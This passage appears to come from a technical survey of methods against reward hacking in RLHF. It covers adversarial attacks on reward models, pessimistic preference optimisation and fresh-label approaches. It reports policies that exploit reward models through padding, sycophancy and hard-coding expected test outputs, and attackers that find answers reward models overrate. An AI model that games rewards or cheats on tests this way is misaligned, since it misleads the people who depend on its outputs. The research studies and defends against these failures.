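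The complaint about APO is fair, since nobody has proved that its alternation converges, but the proofs for the alternative require convexity, which language models do not satisfy. Chu and colleagues also prove that their policy's regret, its shortfall against the best policy for the altered preferences, is at most proportional to $\epsilon$. They claim an advantage over DPO by comparing this upper bound with a lower bound on DPO's regret. But their upper bound applies only to shifts of at most $\epsilon$, and the lower bound for DPO is positive only for shifts larger than $2\epsilon$. No shift meets both conditions, so the comparison does not establish the advantage.

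Their practical algorithm departs further from the theory. The method for finding the worst distribution requires a concave loss, but the DPO loss is convex in the score difference. They replace that loss with the maximum of several straight lines and describe the result as concave, although such a maximum is also convex. For speed, they also solve the problem separately for small groups of pairs.

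In the experiment, the Mistral model had only 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. Over three rounds, it ranked its own answers to the remaining prompts, and the adversary reweighted these pairs before the model trained on them. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 24.4%, against 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone and 15.4% for a rival method in which the model also labels its own answers. On MT-Bench, the model scored 6.68, slightly below the 6.81 of plain DPO.

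The effect of the radius $\epsilon$ is more informative about pessimism:

| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 19.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 23.2% | 19.8% |

Even without an adversary (a radius of zero), the win rate is more than twice that of DPO on the labelled pairs. The adversary adds up to 4.7 points, but the whole gain disappears at a radius of 0.1. To choose a radius, a developer would need to know in advance roughly how wrong the preferences are, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed radius may not suit every round or every set of initial labels.

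### Doubting the direction of each update

In April 2026, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that one adversary for all answers is itself the problem. Since GRPO judges each answer against its group's average, the most damaging error is a wrong sign in that comparison, which makes the policy repeat a bad answer or avoid a good one. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward model's final weights would have to move to flip the sign for answer $j$:

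$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Here $A_j$ is answer $j$'s score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the answer's features, and $\bar h$ is the group's average features. The update multiplies $A_j$ by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$.

If two answers are each at a feature distance of 2 from the average and have advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the adjusted advantages are 0.4 and −0.1, so the policy still learns from the clearly better answer, but less strongly, and becomes slightly less likely to repeat the doubtful one. For an answer below the average, the adversary raises the score. The method is therefore cautious about changing the policy in either direction, whereas a penalty on uncertain rewards always lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers.

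Ono and colleagues show that a shared adversary with the same limit on the weights adds one correction, in a single direction of feature space, to the whole update. The size of the correction varies with each answer's features, but does not depend on whether the answer's own ranking is secure. They describe this as uniform pessimism, under which a securely ranked answer gets the same penalty as a doubtful one, which is somewhat overstated because the two answers' features can differ.

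They compared the methods on summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The baseline is Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The figures are win rates against human-written reference answers, according to a larger reward model or, for the models with 2.8 and 3 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 Nano:

| Task and policy | Before | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
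|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in all six settings, though the margins for the 3-billion-parameter models could be chance. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both policies worse than before, and SignCert-PO reversed this. Caution can also limit improvement, as in the second row, where AdvPO fell well short of training with no protection and SignCert-PO gained nothing. The experimenters tuned every method's hyperparameters by the same judge's win rate, so a developer without access to the true reward could not tune them as well.

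The benefit shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons. The method did not replace the KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed with or without the method when the penalty was very small. The method adds almost no time per training step, while AdvPO took about 45% longer than Dr.GRPO on the smallest model. Ono and colleagues note that their method addresses only errors of sign. A large error in one answer's score can shift the group average and so flip the signs of the others.

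This result seems to conflict with AdvPO's, since Zhang and colleagues found that one shared adversary beat separate penalties. But the separate penalties in their experiment lower every uncertain reward, and SignCert-PO's adjustments do not. Whether the policy can still learn from the secure comparisons may matter more than whether the adversary treats answers together or separately.

All these methods assume that the plausible reward functions include one close to the truth. If they do, pessimism can handle a shortage of data, but it offers little protection against votes biased in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models, an older way to estimate uncertainty, fail when every member relies on the same misleading feature. If labellers consistently favoured longer answers, every function that fits their votes well would overrate length,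 including the one that is worst for the policy. A larger uncertainty set would eventually include functions that don't overrate length, but also many others that contradict the votes for no good reason. Correcting the bias requires evidence about the padded answers themselves.

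## Attacking the reward model in order to repair it

If a reward model overrates padded answers, the most direct remedy is to train it on padded answers marked as bad. Ordinary preference data may contain few of these, so in this version of the game the policy side attacks the reward model by searching for answers that it scores far too high. Developers can then add those answers to the preference data as losing answers and retrain the reward model. The method doesn't need gold answers, but developers must know that the answers it finds are bad.

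Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an adversary should look for cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. Having people check every case is expensive, so recent methods label the answers automatically. Some compare two reward models, some run a checking program, and others rely on how the text was produced. Any of these labels can be wrong, and training on a good answer marked as bad introduces a new fault into the reward model.

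### Adv-RM: answers on which two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model as the attacker. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target $r_1$ and a second one $r_2$, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to solve

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{adv}}}\big[r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1(x,y)>T(x),$$

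where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Any answer below this threshold earns the attacker less than any answer above it.

The weight $\lambda$ on the second model's score keeps a good answer from counting as a failure just because the two models score it differently. Suppose answer A scores 4 with the target and 0.5 with the second model, while answer B scores 1 and −2. The gap is larger for A (3.5 against 3), but both models rate A above average, so it is probably a good answer. At $\lambda=10$, the attacker's reward is −1 for A and 21 for B. Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 8 to 12, so the attacker is rewarded mostly for finding the answer that the second model rates lowest among those the target rates above average.

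A 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement in tests of the attack. An attack succeeded if the target rated the answer above average while the gold model placed it at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average ordinary answer. On training prompts, 93% of attacks succeeded. With equal weights on the two reward models the rate fell to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero, presumably because the attacker then wrote text that both models scored low. Simply training a policy against the target for three times the optimal number of steps succeeded 3% of the time. That policy's answers often had odd formatting but were otherwise good.

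The attack also worked on three published reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep only attacks that pass the threshold and have an unusually large value of $r_1-\lambda r_2$. Each attack becomes the losing answer in a new pair. The winner is one of the starting model's answers that the target scores above average for that prompt. The method assumes only that the winner is better than the attack, a much weaker assumption than APO makes about its gold answers. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.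 The attacker then starts again against the new model.

After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds helped little. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar.

### Policies trained on the repaired model

The main test is whether a policy trained with the repaired reward model improves for longer before over-optimisation sets in. Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward model and compared the result with four alternatives: an ordinary reward model, the average of an ensemble, the average minus the ensemble's standard deviation, and RRM, which adds training pairs with answers taken from other prompts.

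With human preference data, the repaired reward model kept the policy better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as an ordinary reward model did. Training was also the most stable of all five, though RRM came close. In the experiment with a gold model, however, the repair only slightly raised the best score reached during training. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak, after about 50 steps, would have obtained nearly as good a policy. Recognising that peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which the gold model supplied here. Developers usually lack such a measure, and the repair is most useful when they cannot tell when to stop.

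The repaired reward model was as accurate on ordinary answers as a conventionally trained one, scoring 84.0% on RewardBench against 83.3%. Training it took three times as much compute, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, because each round requires training an attacker and a new reward model.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, ran Adv-RM against other defences on specific faults. They measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its summaries were, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test outputs into the program. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

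| Reward used to train the policy | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
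| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM did better than the ensemble on every measure, both here and with the two other models tested. But more than a third of the programming answers were still cheats. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to Adv-RM's reliance on disagreement between reward models. Two reward models trained on the same data share its biases, as the members of an ensemble do, so the attacker gets no reward for finding answers that exploit those biases. Bukharin and colleagues note the same limitation.

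The last two rows of the table are for Beigi and colleagues' own method. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model while escaping detection by a classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A(x,y)$ that an answer is genuinely good. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers reduced the faults somewhat more than Adv-RM did, but also reduced helpfulness. Multiplying the unchanged reward model's score by a power of $A(x,y)$ worked best.

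Beigi and colleagues conclude that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every answer. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because the Auditor also stays frozen while the final policy trains. They argue that training against a Hacker has already exposed the Auditor to harder attacks than ordinary training will produce. Beigi and colleagues also developed the Auditor, so they had more reason to tune it than Adv-RM when comparing the two.

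### Cooper: repairs during policy training

Adv-RM finishes repairing the reward model before the final policy starts training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the reward model at every step of policy training. Its tasks are mathematical problems with known answers, so a program can supply some of the labels.

The program, Math-Verify, extracts the final result from a solution and compares it with the known answer. It often fails to read a result in an unfamiliar format. On 1,098 labelled solutions, it accepted 360, of which 96% were correct. It rejected the other 738, although 204 of them were correct, so only its acceptances are reliable.

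Cooper builds on this asymmetry. Its reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution. In each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to every problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. The reward model then trains on a pair of solutions to each problem, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The winner is one of the policy's new solutions that the program accepts. To make the loser, an assistant language model rewrites the winner so that it ends in a wrong result, and tries again if the program still accepts the rewrite. If the program accepts none of the policy's solutions, the reward model skips that problem.

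Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematical benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The published averages for Qwen are 54.9% before training and 38.9% with the frozen reward model, but the five individual scores average to the values above.)

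Training against the frozen reward model left both policies far worse than before. With Qwen, the average reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while accuracy on test problems collapsed. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. This is strong evidence that updating the reward model can prevent over-optimisation, in a setting where a program measures the true outcome.

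Cooper beats the program alone by only half a percentage point on each model, and a second training run might reverse that lead. A reward model may not be worth the extra computation for problems that a program can check. The combination would be more useful where a program can confirm only a few good answers and a reward model has to judge the rest, but Hong and colleagues did not test such a task.

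It is also unclear why the updates work. The paper attributes the result to a reward model that adapts as the policy changes and so closes off opportunities for exploitation. But the exploits never enter the reward model's training data, because the losing answers are altered copies of correct solutions rather than wrong solutions that it scored highly. Training on these copies may keep the reward model's scores dependent on whether the final result matches the known answer, which would make many exploits fail at once. An experiment could test this by using the policy's own high-scoring errors as the losing answers, though those errors would be hard to identify because the program wrongly rejects many correct answers.

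Throughout Cooper's training, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled solutions stayed at about 89.7%, while the frozen reward model scored 89.4%. The two were about equally accurate on this test, yet the policies trained against them ended up almost 30 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will work when a policy is optimised against it.

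*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) extends the approach to reward models that score each step of a solution. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest trained alternative, averaged over five benchmarks and four problem-solving models. Enlarging the model that generates the attacks helped more than enlarging the reward model.

### Altered copies as a source of failures

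An attack can also start from an existing answer and damage it. In February 2026, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on such damaged copies, along with models that rank search results. They swap or delete characters and words, replace words with ones that the reward model's gradient suggests will raise the score, or insert an unrelated sentence. None of these changes should improve an answer, so the training loss includes a penalty whenever the altered copy $y'$ scores higher than the original $y$:

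$$\max\big(0,\;r_\phi(x,y')-r_\phi(x,y)\big)^2.$$

A further term trains the reward model to rank pairs correctly under the small changes to the text's numerical representation that make ranking hardest. This does not require training a separate policy to attack the reward model.

Tamber and colleagues then attacked the reward models with a search that could make up to 512 rounds of edits. An attack succeeded if a rejected answer ended up scoring higher than the preferred one. For a 3-billion-parameter reward model, random edits succeeded in 63% of cases after the combined training, down from 93% before. When another language model suggested plausible replacement words, the success rate fell only from 99% to 97%. Protection against one type of attack often did not carry over to others. In a test on a search model, a weaker attack search also made the adversarially trained version look much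 safer than it was. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, but a different or more persistent attacker might still succeed.

The more relevant result for preference training comes from using these reward models to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. At both KL penalties tested, the policies drifted less from the starting model than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared the answers of the 8-billion-parameter policies on about 1,800 prompts. The table shows the percentage of wins, ties and losses for adversarial training against ordinary training:

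| Strength of adversarial training | KL penalty 0.01 | KL penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 46.3 / 11.1 / 42.6 | 46.1 / 14.0 / 39.9 |
| High | 46.5 / 11.0 / 42.5 | 45.8 / 15.3 / 38.9 |

The advantages are statistically significant but small, at 4 to 7 points, and the two strengths did not differ significantly. The high-strength reward model had a worse loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary one, but it trained a better policy. As with Cooper, performance on ordinary pairs did not fully reflect how well a reward model trains a policy.

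Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower drift and better answers as reduced exploitation of the reward model. However, the experiment may not have reached the stage at which exploitation lowers quality. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat the starting model in 55.5% of comparisons under the weaker KL penalty and 52.5% under the stronger one, so moving further from the starting model was apparently still improving its answers. If so, adversarial training made the reward a better guide early on, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would delay a later collapse in quality. The study also did not compare its reward models with Adv-RM's.

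### Can the labels be trusted?

When two reward models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Adv-RM always treats the second model as correct. Its attacker searches for answers that the second model scores low, so it will tend to find good answers that this model underrates, just as an ordinary policy finds bad answers that its reward model overrates. These mistakes are therefore systematic, and training on them would give the target the second model's faults.

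To check how often this happens, Bukharin and colleagues showed pairs from their attacks on the published reward models to four human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer. They also asked two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge agreed that the attack was the worse answer:

| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
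|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nvidia 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nvidia 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Annotators thus did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on Nvidia's models. Some of these may be ties, since annotators could call two answers equally good. The 24% is harder to explain. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same answers can fool both language models and reward models. Their procedure also counts a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders of presentation, so inconsistent judging lowers the figure. The human check covered about 50 pairs for each model, drawn from attacks on published reward models rather than from the pairs used in retraining.

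Disagreement is also informative only when it is large. For ordinary answers, its correlation with the gold score was −0.05, so it said almost nothing about quality. For the attacker's answers, it was −0.70. This supports using disagreement to select extreme cases for retraining. It also counts against subtracting the disagreement from every reward, as some ensemble methods do. (AdvPO, despite its similar name, adds no failures to the training data.)

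A second reward model is unnecessary if we already know whether an answer came from a policy trained to write good answers or bad ones. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) train one policy on the human preferences, which should write good answers, and another on the same preferences reversed, which should write bad ones. As each policy writes, the reward model's scores guide the choice among likely next words, towards low scores for the good policy and high scores for the bad one. This should produce good answers that the reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates, whereas Adv-RM looks only for overrated ones.

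This adds about 10% more pairs to the training data. The retrained reward models were on average less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, but slightly more easily misled by capitalised ones. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, both within the sampling error of a 512-pair test. Gemini rated answers as slightly less harmful when the repaired reward model was used, whether for PPO, DPO or selecting the best of 16 answers.

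The label still depends on the policy behaving as intended throughout the answer. If steering towards low scores makes a good policy write a bad answer, the reward model learns to rate that answer highly. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the steered answers still matched the intended behaviour, and report that on average they did. They retrained on these answers without human review, but suggest that a further round of human labelling could make the labels more reliable.

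Cooper's labels are easier to assess. About 4% of the solutions that the program accepts are wrong, so a few winners are wrong. The program's check is weaker for losers, because it marks 37% of correct solutions as wrong. If the assistant failed to introduce an error in 10% of its rewrites, about 4% of the losers that pass the check would in fact be correct. The true share is probably lower, because each rewrite starts from a solution in a format that the program could read.

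Tamber and colleagues can label their examples without a judge, because inserting a random sentence almost never improves an answer. They concede that some of the word replacements in their tests may be valid, in which case a slightly higher score would not be an error. Such labels cover only a narrow range of faults. For example, no rule about edits identifies a fluent answer that flatters the user as bad, because it wasn't made by damaging another answer.

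Beigi and colleagues measured how much the quality of the labels matters. They trained the Auditor on bad examples chosen in different ways and then used it to train a policy:

| Bad examples for the Auditor | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 49.2% | 238 | 39.6% |
| All of the Hacker's answers | 40.3% | 186 | 27.9% |
| Hacker answers that outscore the human-preferred answer | 38.1% | 169 | 21.7% |
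| Hacker answers that a task-specific measure confirms as exploits | 37.2% | 163 | 19.8% |
| Full automatic filter | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The full filter selects answers that outscore the human-preferred one and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction within the reward model's activations. It did at least as well as labels confirmed by a direct measure of each fault, so careful selection did not require a human judge in these tasks. Treating everything the Hacker wrote as bad left about 50% more cheating than the filter did.

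However, the filter treats a score above the human-preferred answer's as a sign of exploitation. Like APO's assumption about gold answers, this assumption fails once the policy becomes better than its data. The direction test may clear some of the policy's better answers, but the others would enter the training data labelled as exploits.

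## The case for new labels, outside penalties or a fixed judge instead

Adversarial methods train the reward model on new answers without collecting new human judgements of them. Suppose a policy starts putting headings in its answers, and neither the old preference pairs nor the gold answers contain any. A reward function that favours headings can fit the old pairs as well as one that penalises them. APO's adversarial loss favours the function that penalises headings, but only because headings distinguish the policy's answers from the gold answers. A few new human comparisons would show whether people like headings.

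Let $H$ stand for what people really prefer, $D$ for the preference pairs and $G$ for the gold answers. Taking the starting models as given, the game computes its reward model from $D$, $G$ and random sampling, so

$$I(H;\,r_\phi)\;\le\;I(H;\,D,G),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on a dataset can add information about its source. It limits how much there is to learn but not how well a method learns it. A reward model fitted once may leave much of $D$ and $G$ unused, and a game might extract more. But if the data leave a question open, further rounds cannot answer it.

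The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from work on a method called URPO. A model's purely self-generated reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and the survey calls external human preference data "a strict prerequisite".

### D2PO: new labels for a discriminator

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, kept it fixed while training a policy against it, and measured its accuracy on pairs of the policy's latest answers. On most of their tasks, the reward model's accuracy fell as the policy trained, at some points to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

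The simplest way to use new labels that arrive during training is to train the policy on each labelled pair with DPO. D2PO also uses them to update a discriminator, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Singhal and colleagues expected that, with little data, a model would learn to judge answers faster than it would learn to write them.

The policy and the discriminator both start from 1,600 labelled pairs. The policy then writes pairs of answers, the discriminator picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy trains on these choices with DPO. At intervals, the program sends the labeller the pairs whose answers have the closest scores, and the new labels update both models. The discriminator trains only on real labels, so its own errors don't enter its training data. Both answers in each newly labelled pair come from the policy, unlike in APO's adversarial pairs. In one task, 4,000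 new labels supported policy training on 64,000 pairs.

Singhal and colleagues compared this approach, D2PO, with using the same labels to train the policy directly. Most of the tests used small models and artificial goals, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text (Word Collector) or using many different nouns. D2PO learned more from the same labels on three of four such tasks, but showed no clear gain on arithmetic. As its main example, the paper reports that D2PO scored about 35 on Word Collector after 100 labels, while direct training needed 300 to reach that score. But the maximum score on that task is 30, so the figures may belong to the noun task.

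Training the policy longer on the same labels does not close the gap. On Word Collector, with 4,000 labels, direct training's score fell from 16.2 after four passes over each batch to 12.3 after eight and 2.1 after sixteen. The discriminator helps by turning each label into many different training pairs. In a more realistic test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 500 labels from GPT-4, D2PO reached a higher reward than the other methods, but results on AlpacaEval 2.0 showed no consistent pattern.

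### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated relabelling cures over-optimisation or only postpones it. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labelled the pairs of answers, a new reward model was trained on the labels, and PPO then trained a policy. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models only 70 or 160 million.

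In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at that divergence when each round's policy restarted from the fine-tuned model. This held even for reward models trained only on the latest round's labels, so fresh labels helped without more training data.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. When the total number of labels was held constant, sampling from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest labels alone, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having more data. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a new reward model.

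The newest study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), updates the reward model far more often. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind on up to 200,000 labels. Their offline baseline collects all labels on the starting model's answers, fits a reward model and then trains the policy. A periodic version retrains both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels, using answers from the latest policy. The online version updates both after every 64 labels.

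The full online method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to help choose the answers that would be most informative to label. Pessimistic methods use the same kind of estimate to restrain the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the online method matched the offline baseline's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

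They also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. This improved somewhat on the offline baseline but did not come close to the version with a reward model. As in D2PO, the reward model generalised from the labelled answers to unlabelled ones. For every prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers and the labeller compared two. The policy trained on that pair and on a second pair, the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

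Even with fresh labels, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small constant to the weight that the policy update gives each answer. That weight is $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other answer in the pair. If one answer has $p=0.7$, the two weights are 0.2 and −0.2, and adding 0.05 changes them to 0.25 and −0.15. The weights no longer cancel, so on balance the update favours the answers that the policy already gives.

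A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and judged the results, so the study shows how efficiently a policy can learn the preferences of an automated labeller that answers instantly. Human labellers take longer, and their preferences vary from person to person.

### Dynalize: penalties from outside the reward model

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and penalises the behaviour that it wrongly rewards. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method of this kind called Dynalize. The reward is

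$$r_t(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in B_t}h_j(x,y),$$

where $B_t$ is the list of penalties in force at step $t$ and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits in answers that the reward model scores highly, and describes a new one in a sentence or two. The habit must appear in answers to at least two prompts, and a further check rejects duplicates of existing penalties. A smaller language model then checks every new answer against the whole list of penalties. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

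The experiments set $\lambda=0.5$, so one penalty cancels a lead of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which corresponds to a preference of 62%. Four penalties cancel a preference of 88%. An answer preferred more strongly than 62% can therefore still score higher after one penalty.

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In counselling, it wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model came from psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model came from readers' preferences. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories:

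| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the scores fell much less after their peak. They also peaked higher, so Dynalize would have helped even a developer who knew exactly when to stop training.

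About half of the counselling gain late in training came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated formulas. Clinical accuracy improved much less, by 0.19 points. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the results, but ratings of the same conversations by two other language models showed gains at least as large. The instructions for finding bad habits list examples such as excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings. Several of the resulting penalties describe these same habits, so some of the knowledge in them came from the people who wrote the instructions.

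Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model with what Dynalize had found. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply that triggered at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model still over-optimised it, mostly through different habits. As before, adding Dynalize gave better results than using the reward model alone.

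This is evidence that repairing the reward model before policy training, as Adv-RM does, may not be enough, but it does not show that new human labels would fail. The extra pairs came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores, so no psychologist judged them, and an error shared by the preferred replies would have remained. The experiment also froze the new reward model during policy training, so Dynalize has not been compared with methods such as Cooper, which updates the reward model at every step.

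Dynalize can only react to a habit after it has appeared in several answers. But its penalties are short texts that a developer can read and delete, whereas a change to a reward model's weights is much harder to inspect.

### A fixed judge with competing policies

Other researchers keep the judge fixed and have policies compete under it. The judge is a preference model $P_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which reads two answers and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. The objective is the Nash equilibrium of the competition:

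$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

IPO maximises the chance of beating a fixed policy $\mu$, whereas here the opponent is whichever policy is hardest to beat. Because the game is symmetric, no opponent beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time, according to the judge.

This objective makes sense even when no score can describe people's preferences. Suppose a third of users rank answers, from best to worst, as brief, detailed, witty; another third rank them detailed, witty, brief; and the rest rank them witty, brief, detailed. Two-thirds of users then prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to witty, and two-thirds prefer witty to brief. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three the same score, so always answering briefly scores as well as any other policy, even though it loses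 to witty answers two times in three. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and cannot lose on average to any opponent.

Finding the equilibrium is difficult because standard updates tend to circle around it. Only the average of all the policies along the way converges, and using that average would require storing many language models. A KL penalty towards a reference policy makes the latest policy converge, but to the equilibrium of a different game that includes the penalty. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, solve the penalised game, make the result the new reference policy, and repeat. Each update is

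$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[A_k]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

where $A_k$ measures how much better than usual an answer does against the opponent's. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards the reference, and the $\eta$ term keeps each step small.

If $\eta$ is small enough, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ per update. At $\eta\alpha=0.1$, a tenfold reduction takes about 24 updates. Wang and colleagues then prove that the penalised equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the original game, but the fast rate applies only within each penalised game, and they prove no rate for the original one. The proofs also assume exact updates to the answer probabilities, whereas training a neural network only approximates them. In practice, one policy plays against an older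 copy of itself, and at fixed intervals the current policy replaces both the opponent and the reference.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds. A separate cost model rated how harmful the answers were, with lower values being safer, and GPT-4o compared them with the starting model's:

| Policy | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost, Harmless prompts | GPT-4o win / tie / loss |
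|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8 / 26.5 / 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9 / 19.3 / 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5 / 10.9 / 9.6% |
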